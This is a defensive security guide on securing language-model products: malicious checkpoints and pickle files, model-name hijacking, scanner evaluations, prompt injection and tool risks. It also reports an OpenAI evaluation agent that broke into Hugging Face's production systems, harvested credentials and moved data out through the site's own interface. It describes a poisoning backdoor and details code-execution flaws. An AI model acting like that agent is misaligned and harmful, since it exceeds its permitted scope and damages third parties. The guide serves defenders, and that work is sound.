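# Security Skills for Systems Built on Language Models: Model Supply Chains, Data Protection and Tool Protocols

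## What DevSecOps covers and what a language model adds

DevSecOps (development, security and operations) means building security checks into the automated process by which teams write, test, release and run software. In the older approach, a security team reviewed a product shortly before release. *DevSecOps Practices*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) open for comment in autumn 2026, calls moving that work towards the start "shift-left". Teams make this change because attackers target the machines and accounts developers use to build software, and because most products contain a great deal of other people's code, whose upkeep the buyer can rarely see.

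A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer text. When a team builds one into a product, the model goes through the same process as the rest of the product. Much of that process still works, but some of it relies on assumptions that nobody had much reason to write down because ordinary programs met them.

### An ordinary service, from commit to production

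For example, a shop might run a help desk, a web service where customers report problems with their orders and read the staff's answers. The service consists of the shop's own code, a database of customers and orders, and dozens of open-source packages. To let customers attach a photograph of a broken item, a developer writes the code and commits it, which means recording the change in the shared repository.

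A colleague reads the change before it joins the main version (code review), and a static analysis tool searches the source for known kinds of mistake. A classic mistake is to paste a customer's text straight into a database command, because a customer who types a fragment of a command can then make the database run it. The standard fix is to send the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. This fix depends on a clear separation between code and data, and code review depends on a competent reader being able to tell from the source what a program will do.

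The photo feature needs an image library. A dependency scanner compares the name and version of every package with public lists of known flaws. The team also pins the library to one exact version by its hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single byte. NIST recommends both pinning packages this way and keeping copies of them in an internal repository. Scanning rests on the assumption that a flaw belongs to a particular version of a package and that a later version can remove it.

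The build system then writes a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the software's components. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published in July 2026, sets the current baseline and replaces a 2021 version. The list has to include the dependencies of dependencies, however deep they go. When a flaw is reported in a library, the shop should be able to search the list and, if the library isn't there, conclude that the flaw does not affect the help desk.

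The build runs on a temporary machine, which produces the package and a signed statement of the source code and process used to build it. At deployment, the production system checks the signature. A valid signature shows who built the package and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the package is safe. The team relies on source review for that, so a signed build is most useful when someone can trace the package back to the source a colleague reviewed.

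Automated tests run on another temporary machine. They rely on the same code behaving the same way each time. If the upload page rejected an oversized file yesterday, it should reject that file tomorrow. The service fetches the database password from a secret store at start-up, and a scanner checks the code for passwords left there by accident. Such scanners work because most credentials have a recognisable form.

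Two further controls limit the damage if all this fails. Least privilege means the help desk's account can read and write tickets but cannot open the payroll, and the service checks who owns each ticket before showing it to a customer. Sandboxing means the image library runs in an isolated process without network access, so an attacker who takes over the library with a malicious photograph gains very little.

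Once the feature is live, the service logs who did what, and monitoring software raises an alert when the activity looks abnormal. The team's incident response plan sets out who investigates, how to return to the previous version and which passwords to replace. At this stage, the team assumes that the log will show the cause and that the cause can be fixed.

### The same service with a language model

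The shop now wants the help desk to draft replies using a language model. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers set during training. A training program gives the model some text, has it predict the next word fragment, and adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment a little more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific collection of text. The shop might fine-tune the model on two years of old tickets to get replies in its own tone.

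Few teams train a model from scratch. Most either send text to a company that runs one or download a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights, with some configuration files) from a model hub, a public site for models and datasets such as Hugging Face. Suppose the shop downloads a checkpoint.

The weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The model's only other source of information is its context, the text that the service gives it for one response. The context includes the shop's instructions, the customer's message, and anything else the service adds. In retrieval, the service searches the order database and the help pages and pastes the passages it finds into the context.

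So far the model only writes text. To let it act, the shop describes some tools to it, such as one that issues refunds. The model can then write a structured request (refund, order number, amount), which is known as a tool call. The surrounding program, which is ordinary software, decides whether to carry out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A model that works through tools over several steps is an agent. Many products now connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call external tools and data sources. Even with tools, the model only produces text, and a program with an account and access rights carries out the actions. This helps defenders because security teams know how to restrict accounts and access rights.

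The separation between code and data weakens most. The shop's instructions, the customer's complaint and the retrieved help page all reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers mark the parts and train models to rank the operator's instructions above other text, but this is a learned tendency, and the model has no real equivalent of a database's separate channel for commands. A complaint can therefore contain a sentence that the model follows as if the shop had written it, which is called prompt injection. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) calls "the blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data" a unique challenge of the field. The checkpoint also blurs this boundary. Most engineers would class it as data, but some checkpoint formats can carry code that runs on loading.

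Reading the source code also tells a reviewer far less about a language model than about ordinary software. The code that runs a model is fairly short and would look much the same whether the model was helpful or sabotaged. The difference is in the weights, and nobody can compare two checkpoints line by line like two versions of a program. Testing partly makes up for this, but it covers only the inputs the tester thought of, and a model may answer the same question differently on different days because most services add some randomness to the choice of words.

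Hashes and signatures still work as they did before, so altering one number in the weights changes the hash. But the shop can no longer trace the weights back to something a colleague has read. Booth and colleagues point out that the code defining a model suits ordinary version control, but the final weights exist only after training, and developers struggle to track every step of the collection and processing that led to them. The bill of materials may also be incomplete, because CISA allows it to leave out files that are not code and defines the hash field for executable components. On that reading, the help desk's list could name every package and omit the weights, the one component that determines what customers are told. CISA applies the baseline to AI software but adds no fields for it, and refers readers to separate guidance that the G7 countries issued in May 2026.

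Language models also complicate permissions. If the shop fine-tunes on old tickets, it combines thousands of records, each with an owner, into one set of weights that doesn't track ownership. Any customer who can write to the model may then be able to extract another customer's data. Retrieval is easier to secure because the service can run each search with the permissions of the customer who is asking, which keeps other people's tickets out of the context. A shop that can choose should therefore keep personal records in the database and out of the training set. Tools raise a related problem because the refund tool runs with the shop's permissions, no matter who wrote the text that triggered it. Security engineers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using legitimate permissions that they themselves lack.

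Incident response becomes slower and less certain. Logs detailed enough to explain an AI feature's failure contain what customers typed, so the logs need protecting too. There may also be no patch, because changing what a model has learned means training it again. Rolling back to the previous checkpoint may not help, since it may have the same fault.

Pinning, secret storage, sandboxing and narrow access rights are the DevSecOps controls that carry over best to systems built on language models, because they do not depend on understanding the model. For example, if a refund tool cannot pay out more than 50 euros without staff approval, that limit applies whatever the model writes.

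### Three areas and nine cases

These weaknesses appear in three places. The first is the model supply chain, the route by which a finished model reaches the team that uses it. The second is training and inference data, the text used to form a model's weights or to give it context when the finished model runs (inference). The third is tool protocols and their packages, which connect the model to other systems. Nine cases from 2025 and 2026 show what goes wrong in these places.

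| Area | Case | Nearest conventional practice |
|---|---|---|
| Model supply chain | Models and datasets that ran code when loaded | Malware scanning, sandboxing |
| Model supply chain | Model names that led to someone else's files | Pinning |
| Model supply chain | A backdoor planted with 250 documents | Code review, testing |
| Training and inference data | Training text recovered from finished models | Access control on records |
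| Training and inference data | EchoLeak, an email that made an assistant leak company data | Separation of code from data |
| Training and inference data | Prompts exposed in network traffic and stored logs | Encryption, log management |
| Tool protocols | Poisoned tool descriptions in MCP | Review of third-party components |
| Tool protocols | Access rights in the July 2026 version of MCP | Least privilege |
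| Tool protocols | Connector packages that were hijacked or changed unnoticed | Dependency scanning, pinning |

The backdoor case could fit in either of the first two areas, since the attacker plants the backdoor through training data. It belongs with the supply chain because the team that downloads the model gets the backdoor without seeing the training documents that caused it.

### NIST's list of additions

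In July 2024 NIST published SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues, which lists what developers of AI models should add to conventional practice. It is a profile, meaning a version adapted to one use, of NIST's general list of good practice for software producers, the *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF). The SSDF sorts its practices into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. SP 800-218A goes through the framework task by task, gives each task a priority and adds advice on AI models.

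Most tasks still apply, with a note or two added. Six are new, and five of those concern data or weights. Developers should protect training, testing and fine-tuning data against unauthorised access and changes (PS.1.2 in NIST's numbering), and do the same for weights and configuration (PS.1.3), with measures such as encryption, hashes and signatures in proportion to the risk. They should check data for signs of poisoning or tampering before using it (PW.3.1), record where it came from and which of it has no known origin (PW.3.2), and include hostile examples in training and testing (PW.3.3). The sixth new task is to monitor the development environment continuously (PO.5.3).

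Some of the notes on old tasks matter more for a team like the help desk's, which takes its model from elsewhere. Under PW.4.4, the team should verify an acquired model's integrity, provenance and security before using it, and scan and test it thoroughly. Under PS.3.2, which covers the fine-tuning problem, Booth and colleagues advise organisations to track models trained on sensitive data and to consider restricting each one to people who already have access to that data. A help desk open to every customer could hardly meet that condition with a model trained on everyone's tickets. Under RV.2.2, Booth and colleagues call for criteria, set in advance, for withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier one, and suggest being ready to carry on without it.

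The profile is better at naming outcomes than at explaining how to reach them. PW.7.2 recommends scanning all models for backdoors, but it belongs to a practice for reviewing human-readable code, and model weights are not human-readable. The profile's introduction acknowledges that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly with ease. For a later version, NIST was considering adding short examples of how to carry out each task. Some of the priorities also look outdated. The profile only suggests considering safer file formats for saved models, under a low-priority task (PW.6.1), although a format that cannot contain code prevents a whole class of attacks with little effort.

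The profile's larger limit is its scope. It covers building models and integrating them into other software, but not deployment, operation or most of data governance. It therefore contains much guidance on the model supply chain and training data. It also includes guidance on logging and validating a model's inputs and outputs (PW.5.1), but little on what an agent may do with its tools once the service is running.

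SP 800-218A remains current. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that prompted it, President Biden's order 14110 of 2023, but NIST still presented the profile as final on a page updated in April 2026. The underlying general framework is under revision. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft published in December 2025, adds two practices, one on continuous improvement and one on reliable updates, neither specific to AI. NIST planned to finish it by the end of March 2026, but the April page still listed version 1.1 as final.

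Other groups at NIST have begun work on operation. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, includes detecting and recovering from attacks on AI systems. It also mentions a companion series, still in development, that adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI. There is less guidance for agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has built two demonstration pipelines that use generative AI, and plans a third to show how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents during software development, according to its *Secure Software Development, Security, and Operations (DevSecOps) Practices*. The team was still scoping the third pipeline in autumn 2026.

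## Models and datasets that ran code when loaded

A checkpoint from a model hub is a folder containing the model's weights, which take up most of the space, a configuration file that describes the model's structure, files for splitting text into word fragments and, for models with an unusual design, Python code. The help desk's developer would probably open none of these files, because one line of code downloads the folder and builds the model. That step can run an attacker's code, although most engineers think of it as reading data. Loading a dataset carries the same risk.

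### Code execution through a configuration file

Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library for loading and running models, has a setting called `trust_remote_code` for this danger. When it is False, the default, the library should not run any Python code that comes with a model. Some companies forbid developers to change the setting, and automated checks search source code for places where it is set to True.

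In February 2026 the security company Pluto Security reported a flaw (CVE-2026-4372) that let a model run code with the setting still at False. Its paper *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces the flaw to how Transformers copied every field of the configuration file onto an internal settings object without checking the names against a list of permitted ones. One internal setting, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for attention, the calculation that relates each word fragment to the others. The library's developers had expected some tampering with this setting, so they overwrote the public version when reading a file and deleted the internal version when writing one. They did not delete the internal version when reading, so an attacker's value stayed in place.

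Since March 2025, developers had also been able to store fast attention code on the hub in packages called kernels. If the setting contained a name in the hub's usual form, an owner and a repository, Transformers downloaded that repository and imported it as a Python package. Importing a package runs code in it, and the kernel loader never checked `trust_remote_code`. An attacker needed two repositories, one with the code and one with a normal-looking model whose configuration named the first. The victim saw no warning when the model loaded.

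The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x of Transformers, and only on machines that also had the optional `kernels` package. Version 4.56.0 came out on 29 August 2025 and the repaired version, 5.3.0, on 4 March 2026, 187 days later. In that time, Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions, but this greatly overstates the exposure because `kernels` had only about 1.7 million downloads. Build systems also download the same package repeatedly, so neither figure is a count of people or machines. Pluto Security argues that requiring `kernels` concentrated the risk, since the package is most common on servers with graphics processors, which often hold a company's credentials and data. That is plausible, but the smaller figure is still the better guide to how many installations an attacker could have reached.

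The attack also needed somebody to load a malicious model. Pluto Security demonstrated the flaw with its own model, and cites another case to show how quickly a malicious repository can spread. Open-OSS/privacy-filter topped the hub's trending list and reached roughly 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole browser data, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Its victims had to start a script by hand, whereas an attack using CVE-2026-4372 would only have required them to load the model.

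Hugging Face fixed the flaw within ten days of the report. Version 5.3.0 ignores the internal setting in a downloaded configuration. It also blocks kernels from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection unless the developer sets `trust_remote_code` to True. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields. The fix blocks two named fields and accepts all others, so it works only if the developers have identified every dangerous field.

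A dependency scanner would have alerted the shop late, because the public advisory for this flaw appeared on 24 May 2026, 81 days after the fix. The release notes had listed an unspecified security vulnerability among routine repairs. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected in its entry *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), but does not mention that the attack needs the optional package. A scanner that relies on this entry will therefore also flag installations that Pluto Security considers safe.

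Other routine checks would also have failed. A search of the shop's code for `trust_remote_code=True` would have found nothing. A malware scan of the model's folder would have found a valid configuration file with a plausible entry, because the malicious code was in a different repository. Teams that used the affected versions can still search their stored configuration files for the internal setting's name, which should not appear in a file from the hub.

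A second flaw in the same library, CVE-2026-5241, involved LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. LightGlue's configuration refers to another model, which Transformers loads along with it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the library took the value of `trust_remote_code` for that other model from the downloaded configuration file, so an attacker's file could set it to True even if the developer had set it to False. OSV lists only version 5.2.0 as affected and does not list a fixed version.

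In the kernel case the library never checked the safety setting, while in the LightGlue case it checked the setting but used the attacker's value. Developers can't see either mistake in their own code, where the setting is False. Anyone who reviews a loading library should confirm that only the calling program can choose the value of a safety setting, and that the library checks that value on every path that can run code.

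### Pickle files and what safetensors removes

These were mistakes in one library, and its developers could fix them. Pickle is harder to deal with because running code is part of how the format works.

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the object. Most of them create ordinary values such as numbers and lists. Others import a function by name and call it with arguments stored in the file. Complex objects need this because a library may have its own function for rebuilding an array, for example. But the format does not limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands when the file is loaded, before anyone uses the model. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, nevertheless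 adopted pickle as its standard format in 2018, and much of the field followed.

Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a short description of their names and shapes, so loading it means copying numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, and independent auditors have examined it. GGUF, a 2023 format that many people use to run language models on their own computers, is similarly restricted.

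Safetensors removes code from the weights file only. The attack through the configuration file still works on a model with safetensors weights, and any Python code in the folder can still run if the developer agrees to it. Publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle version beside the new one, where a program may still load it. Conversion also doesn't change how the model behaves, so a backdoor in the weights survives.

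Pickle is still common on the hub, although much less so among new models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference suggests that most publishers of new models have moved to safer formats. It doesn't measure the change in pickle's share of the whole hub, because *DITTO* left out the older repositories, which are still there.

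Some of the pickle files still distributed with language models are by-products of fine-tuning. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 published their weights as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of all three with an added pickle file of training settings. The help desk's team might well choose a version like that because someone has already adapted it to customer service.

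### How well scanners and restricted loaders work

Teams that have to use pickle files have two main defences. A scanner reads the file before loading and usually compares the functions named in the file with a list of dangerous ones, so it tends to miss dangerous functions that nobody has listed. A restricted loader calls only functions on a list of safe ones, so it blocks harmless models that need an unlisted function.

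PyTorch has used a restricted loader by default since November 2024. When Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models, 15.4% had at least one file that the restricted loader would not load. The maintainers of some libraries switch the restriction off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this to load its own models, so its users lose the protection without having chosen to. Even with the restriction on, a crafted file could run code through CVE-2025-32434, a vulnerability published in April 2025.

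Three research groups have tested such tools on large sets of models. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a restricted loader that analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, and tested it on 252 benign and 84 malicious models. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun hid code in 3,000 models using three techniques and compared these with 3,000 benign models in *ShadowPickle* (July 2026). Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, and tested it on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. In the table, "missed" is the share of malicious models that a tool let through, and "false alarms" is the share of benign models that it flagged or blocked.

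| Tool | Type | PickleBall test: missed / false alarms | ShadowPickle test: missed / false alarms | DITTO test: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 10.7% / 6.3% | 100% / 0% | 8.4% / 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Scanner | not tested | 100% / 0% | 0% / 28.7% |
| Fickling | Scanner | not tested | 0% / 94.5% | 1.2% / 99.5% |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that runs the file | 47.6% / 0% | 10.6% / 0% | not tested |
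| PyTorch's default | Restricted loader | 0% / 37.7% | 32.0% / 1.8% | not tested |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0% / 20.2% | not tested | not tested |
| DITTO | Scanner with a language model | not tested | not tested | 0% / 0.7% |

ModelScan missed about a tenth of the malicious models in two of the tests and all of them in the ShadowPickle test. The tool was much the same each time, but Pradhan and colleagues designed the ShadowPickle models to avoid the functions on scanners' lists. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) had already found 22 routes by which common libraries load pickle files, 19 of which every scanner they tested overlooked. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could use, 89% of which got past even the best scanner.

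PickleScan's results vary even more, from missing every attack to missing none. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since Qin and colleagues counted a PickleScan warning about an unfamiliar function as a detection even if it didn't identify the attack. In the ShadowPickle test, the open-source version raised no alarm, but the version that runs on Hugging Face marked two of the three techniques as suspicious.

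The ShadowPickle attacks also require more of the victim than an ordinary malicious model does. In each one, the victim must install a package or download an extra file, and two of the three techniques work only if the victim turns off PyTorch's restricted loader. The third got past that loader in 961 of 1,000 models, but only on a machine where the victim had already installed the attacker's package, which is dangerous whatever model they load. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against relying on scanners than against relying on the restricted loader.

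False alarms depend just as heavily on the sample. PyTorch's loader blocked 37.7% of benign models in the PickleBall test and 1.8% in the ShadowPickle test. All 95 models it blocked in the PickleBall test came from four of the sixteen libraries, so a team that uses one of the other twelve could leave the restriction on and still load its models. The ShadowPickle sample consisted of popular text-generation models, and Pradhan and colleagues had excluded any that Hugging Face's scanners flagged. That helps explain why PickleScan and ModelScan, which are open versions of two of those scanners, raised no false alarms on the rest.

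DITTO has a much lower rate of false alarms because it looks at how a file uses a function. Many image-recognition models, for example, call a standard Python function that looks up part of an object. Attackers can use the same function, so its name alone is weak evidence of an attack. DITTO follows the file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, records what each unfamiliar function would have done, and gives the relevant part of the record to a language model, which judges whether it looks like ordinary loading. This takes about four seconds per model, compared with about a fifth of a second for the older scanners.

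DITTO's figures are the best so far, but the sample of 92 malicious models is small and was not built to defeat DITTO. The result also depends on the language model used. When Qin and colleagues substituted GPT-4.1-nano, an older and smaller model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92. Text from the malicious file reaches the language model, so an attacker could try prompt injection. DITTO withstood the one example that Qin and colleagues describe, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. They also assume that nobody has already tampered with the user's machine, which excludes attacks that use the third ShadowPickle technique.

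For the help desk, the sensible policy is to accept only safetensors or GGUF weights when they are available, and to keep the restricted loader on when they aren't. A scanner's warning is a reason to stop and inspect the file, but a clean result is much weaker evidence, because an attacker can run the public scanners too and keep changing the file until none of them flags it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

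Hugging Face lets visitors preview and search datasets that anyone may upload. Its servers have to read those datasets, so the company can't be selective about what it loads the way a team like the shop's can. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to get from one of these servers into the company's production systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* identifies the intruder as an AI agent from an OpenAI evaluation of its models' hacking abilities.

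The intruder used the dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the program that reads uploads. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described both as ways to run code. The company's fuller account of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), shows that the first only exposed files. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the summary of that account. HDF5, a format for large arrays of numbers, lets a file refer to data stored elsewhere on the same machine. The intruder used this feature to make the worker read its own local files as though they belonged to the dataset. This exposed the worker's source code and, more seriously, its secrets and access tokens.

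The second weakness did let the intruder run code. The dataset's configuration could contain a template, which is text with blanks for a program to fill in. Jinja2, the software that filled in the blanks, can also evaluate expressions, and the intruder's expression ran commands on the worker. In both weaknesses, as in the Transformers flaw, the dangerous content was in a description of the data, and a feature that developers had added for convenience acted on it.

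From the worker, the intruder gained control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters (groups of servers that run the company's services) over a weekend. It also got into the systems that hold its source code. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 separate actions dated between 9 and 13 July from the logs.

The intrusion did little damage to customers, given how deep it went. The intruder opened five customer datasets, which appear to contain challenges and solutions from the evaluation, and read some operational records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It also checked its published packages and its container images, the ready-made bundles from which its services start, and found them clean. This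 matters beyond Hugging Face because an intruder who could alter packages or popular models on the hub would have had a route into many other companies. The findings come from Hugging Face's own investigation, which included outside forensic specialists.

During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial language models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident.

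### Loading files in an isolated worker

Neither safety settings nor scanners are reliable, so a team should assume that loading an untrusted file may run code, and should limit what that code can do. It should load untrusted models and datasets in an isolated worker that holds no secrets and has no open network access. Pluto Security similarly recommends a container (a walled-off environment for one program) with no credentials from the host machine, no outbound connections and few file permissions.

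For the help desk, this means splitting one line of code into two programs. The first has network access and downloads the model's files into a folder, but never loads them. The second runs on a temporary machine without network access, where it loads the files from that folder and runs the team's tests. The team then deletes the machine. The same arrangement works for a public dataset of customer-service conversations that the shop wants to use for fine-tuning.

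The rule would have worked well against CVE-2026-4372 if the team had blocked all network access. Transformers had to fetch the malicious package during loading, so the download would have failed on a disconnected machine. Many teams would instead have blocked everything except Hugging Face, but the attacker's package was hosted there too, so it would have downloaded and run as usual. It might also have sent data out through Hugging Face. During the July intrusion, the agent used Hugging Face's own interface and datasets under its control to carry the output of its commands. Keeping secrets off the worker would at least have left little worth sending.

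With CVE-2026-5241, the malicious code could be in the model's own folder, so disconnecting the worker would not stop it from running. But the code would have nothing to steal and no way to send data out.

The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder test, because the company already processed datasets on separate workers. The problem was that those workers could reach too much. Blocking the network would not have stopped the intruder from exploiting the first weakness, because the dataset service returned the file contents in its normal output. The news site Forkast notes that network controls do not help when the flaw is in the local processing. Removing the secrets would have left the intruder with the worker's source code and little else. Blocking the network matters more for the second weakness, because the intruder went on from the worker to the internal network and to the cloud provider's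 metadata service, an internal address from which programs can obtain credentials. According to Forkast, Hugging Face has since blocked its workers from that service and limited each credential of an internal connection service to one cluster.

A real dataset service cannot follow the rule exactly, because its workers need some access to fetch uploads and store results. The nearest equivalent is a token that expires within minutes and covers a single dataset, or a separate program that delivers the files and collects the output. A container may also provide too little isolation when strangers can upload anything, because containers on one machine share its operating system, and this intruder did get from a worker to the underlying machine. A separate virtual machine for each job costs more but gives better protection.

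The rule also doesn't cover what happens after testing. If a model passes its tests in isolation and the shop copies the whole folder to the production server, the server will load the same configuration file and run the same code, this time next to real customer data. The team should copy only the weights, as safetensors, and a configuration that someone has checked field by field. Malicious code in the worker could have altered those weights, so they remain as untrusted as the original download.

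The production server can also stay isolated. The process that runs the model needs no database password or internet connection, because the surrounding program looks up orders and carries out tool calls.

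## Model names that led to someone else's files

An isolated worker limits what a downloaded model can do, but the shop still needs to know whose model it has downloaded. Code that fetches a model from Hugging Face normally gives the publisher's account and the model's name, separated by a slash. Hugging Face then returns whatever that account currently offers under that name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that the account may no longer belong to the publisher the developer had in mind.

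### How a stranger takes over a name

Account names on the hub are unique, but once an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name. Saraf and Balassiano explain the consequences with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model `toothfAIry` finds cavities in dental images. In their example, medical platforms and open-source projects refer to the model in their code as `DentalAI/toothfAIry`.

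Suppose DentalAI deletes its account. Its model `toothfAIry` disappears, and every program that requests it gets a 404 "not found" error. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI, creates a model with the same name as the old one and uploads altered files. The programs start working again, now with the attacker's model. The outage is a warning, but a busy team may not investigate it once the programs are working.

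Users get no such warning when a model is transferred. Suppose another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and moves the `toothfAIry` model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one (status code 307), so nobody has to change any code. The administrators then delete the old account, which they no longer need. The redirect keeps working until an attacker registers DentalAI and uploads a model under the same name. The upload takes priority over the redirect, so programs that still use the old name load the altered model instead of the genuine one, without any interruption.

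Hugging Face documents redirects for single repositories that someone renames or transfers, but it is less clear what happens when an organisation renames itself. In July 2026, a user answering a question in the forum thread *How to change your username* could find nothing that promised redirects for a renamed organisation or said whether its old name stays reserved. A publisher that moves or closes can prevent someone else from taking the old name by keeping the account open, even if it is empty.

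### Cloud catalogues that fetched models by name

Many companies choose models from a cloud provider's catalogue and never deal with Hugging Face directly, but some of these catalogues fetch the files from Hugging Face by name. Saraf and Balassiano found models in Google's Vertex AI that Google still marked as verified although their publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. They registered one of the names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers, and deployed it through Vertex AI. The code ran in a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment. Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, also listed several models with reusable names, though Saraf and Balassiano describe no attack there.

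Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks deployment of those models. An attacker may still evade the scan by registering a name within hours of its deletion, because the publisher would then appear to exist again. Saraf and Balassiano also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions a change only at Google.

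These were demonstrations, and Saraf and Balassiano report no case of a criminal using the method. But they found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects, so criminals had the opportunity. Some of the names were in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, so a team that checks its own code should search those too.

The easiest defence is to pin the model to one commit, a recorded state of the repository, using the `revision` setting in Hugging Face's libraries. A commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the repository's contents, so an attacker who recreates `DentalAI/toothfAIry` with different files cannot reproduce it, and the download fails. Setting `revision` to a branch name such as `main` does not give this protection, because the attacker's repository can also have a `main` branch.

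Pinning does not keep a model available. If the publisher deletes it, the help desk's next deployment will fail, so Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage. Pinning also covers only the repository it refers to. In the Transformers flaw, the malicious configuration named a second repository. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a larger model, and its configuration usually names that model in the same way. A team that pins only the adapter may therefore get the larger model from whoever now holds that name.

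### Names that imitate well-known ones

Instead of waiting for an abandoned account, an attacker can register a name that resembles a famous one, which is known as typosquatting. By mid-2025, a comparison of 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with the 100 most downloaded had found 1,574 potential squatters. About 160 of these (10.4%) had suspicious or harmful features. Among 127,011 organisation accounts, 302 had names that fitted the pattern, and about 15 of those showed clear malicious intent. Most lookalikes therefore seem harmless, although the count leaves out imitations of models outside the top 100.

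Harmless lookalikes are common because publishers often name a derived model after the original and add a size, version or file format. With software packages, a small change to a popular name is suspicious in itself. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) found that such changes are normal in model names, and concluded that detectors designed for packages will miss some attacks.

Popularity is not a reliable guide either. In May 2026, the malicious repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter topped the hub's trending list. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a tool for finding and removing personal data in text, which OpenAI had released only in April (The Hacker News, 2026). *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes how the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link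 to OpenAI's documentation, and added an instruction to run a script. The repository showed 244,000 downloads, a figure HiddenLayer considers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names matching one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts.

HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical malicious script in six repositories under another account, `anthfu`. The repositories had plausible model names, such as `DeepSeek-V4-Pro`, so a developer would have had to notice the unfamiliar account.

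Account names can mislead as well. Protect AI, another security company, found malicious code under an account called `facebook-llama`, which a developer could easily mistake for an official account of Meta, the company behind Facebook and the Llama models. In May 2025 the Debian project, which makes a widely used version of Linux, found that someone had already taken the name `debian`. *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?* (Kastner, 2025) reports that the existing account did not seem to be linked to the project's email domain. After Kastner contacted Hugging Face, the project got a temporary account that people with a debian.org address could join. Control of an email domain is much better evidence of identity than a name that anyone can register.

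### Hashes, signatures, provenance and inventories

A team that stops relying on names has four questions to ask about a model, and good evidence on one may not help answer the others.

| Question | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the same file? | Hash | Whether the original file was safe |
| Who vouches for it? | Signature | Whether the signer is honest and careful |
| How was it made? | Provenance record | Whether anyone but the maker can confirm the record |
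| What is in the system? | AI bill of materials | Whether the list is complete and true |

The fake privacy filter shows how little a matching hash can guarantee. Its script used a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity` to fetch commands from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could therefore alter the attack without changing the repository, and a pinned hash would still have matched.

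### Signing a model

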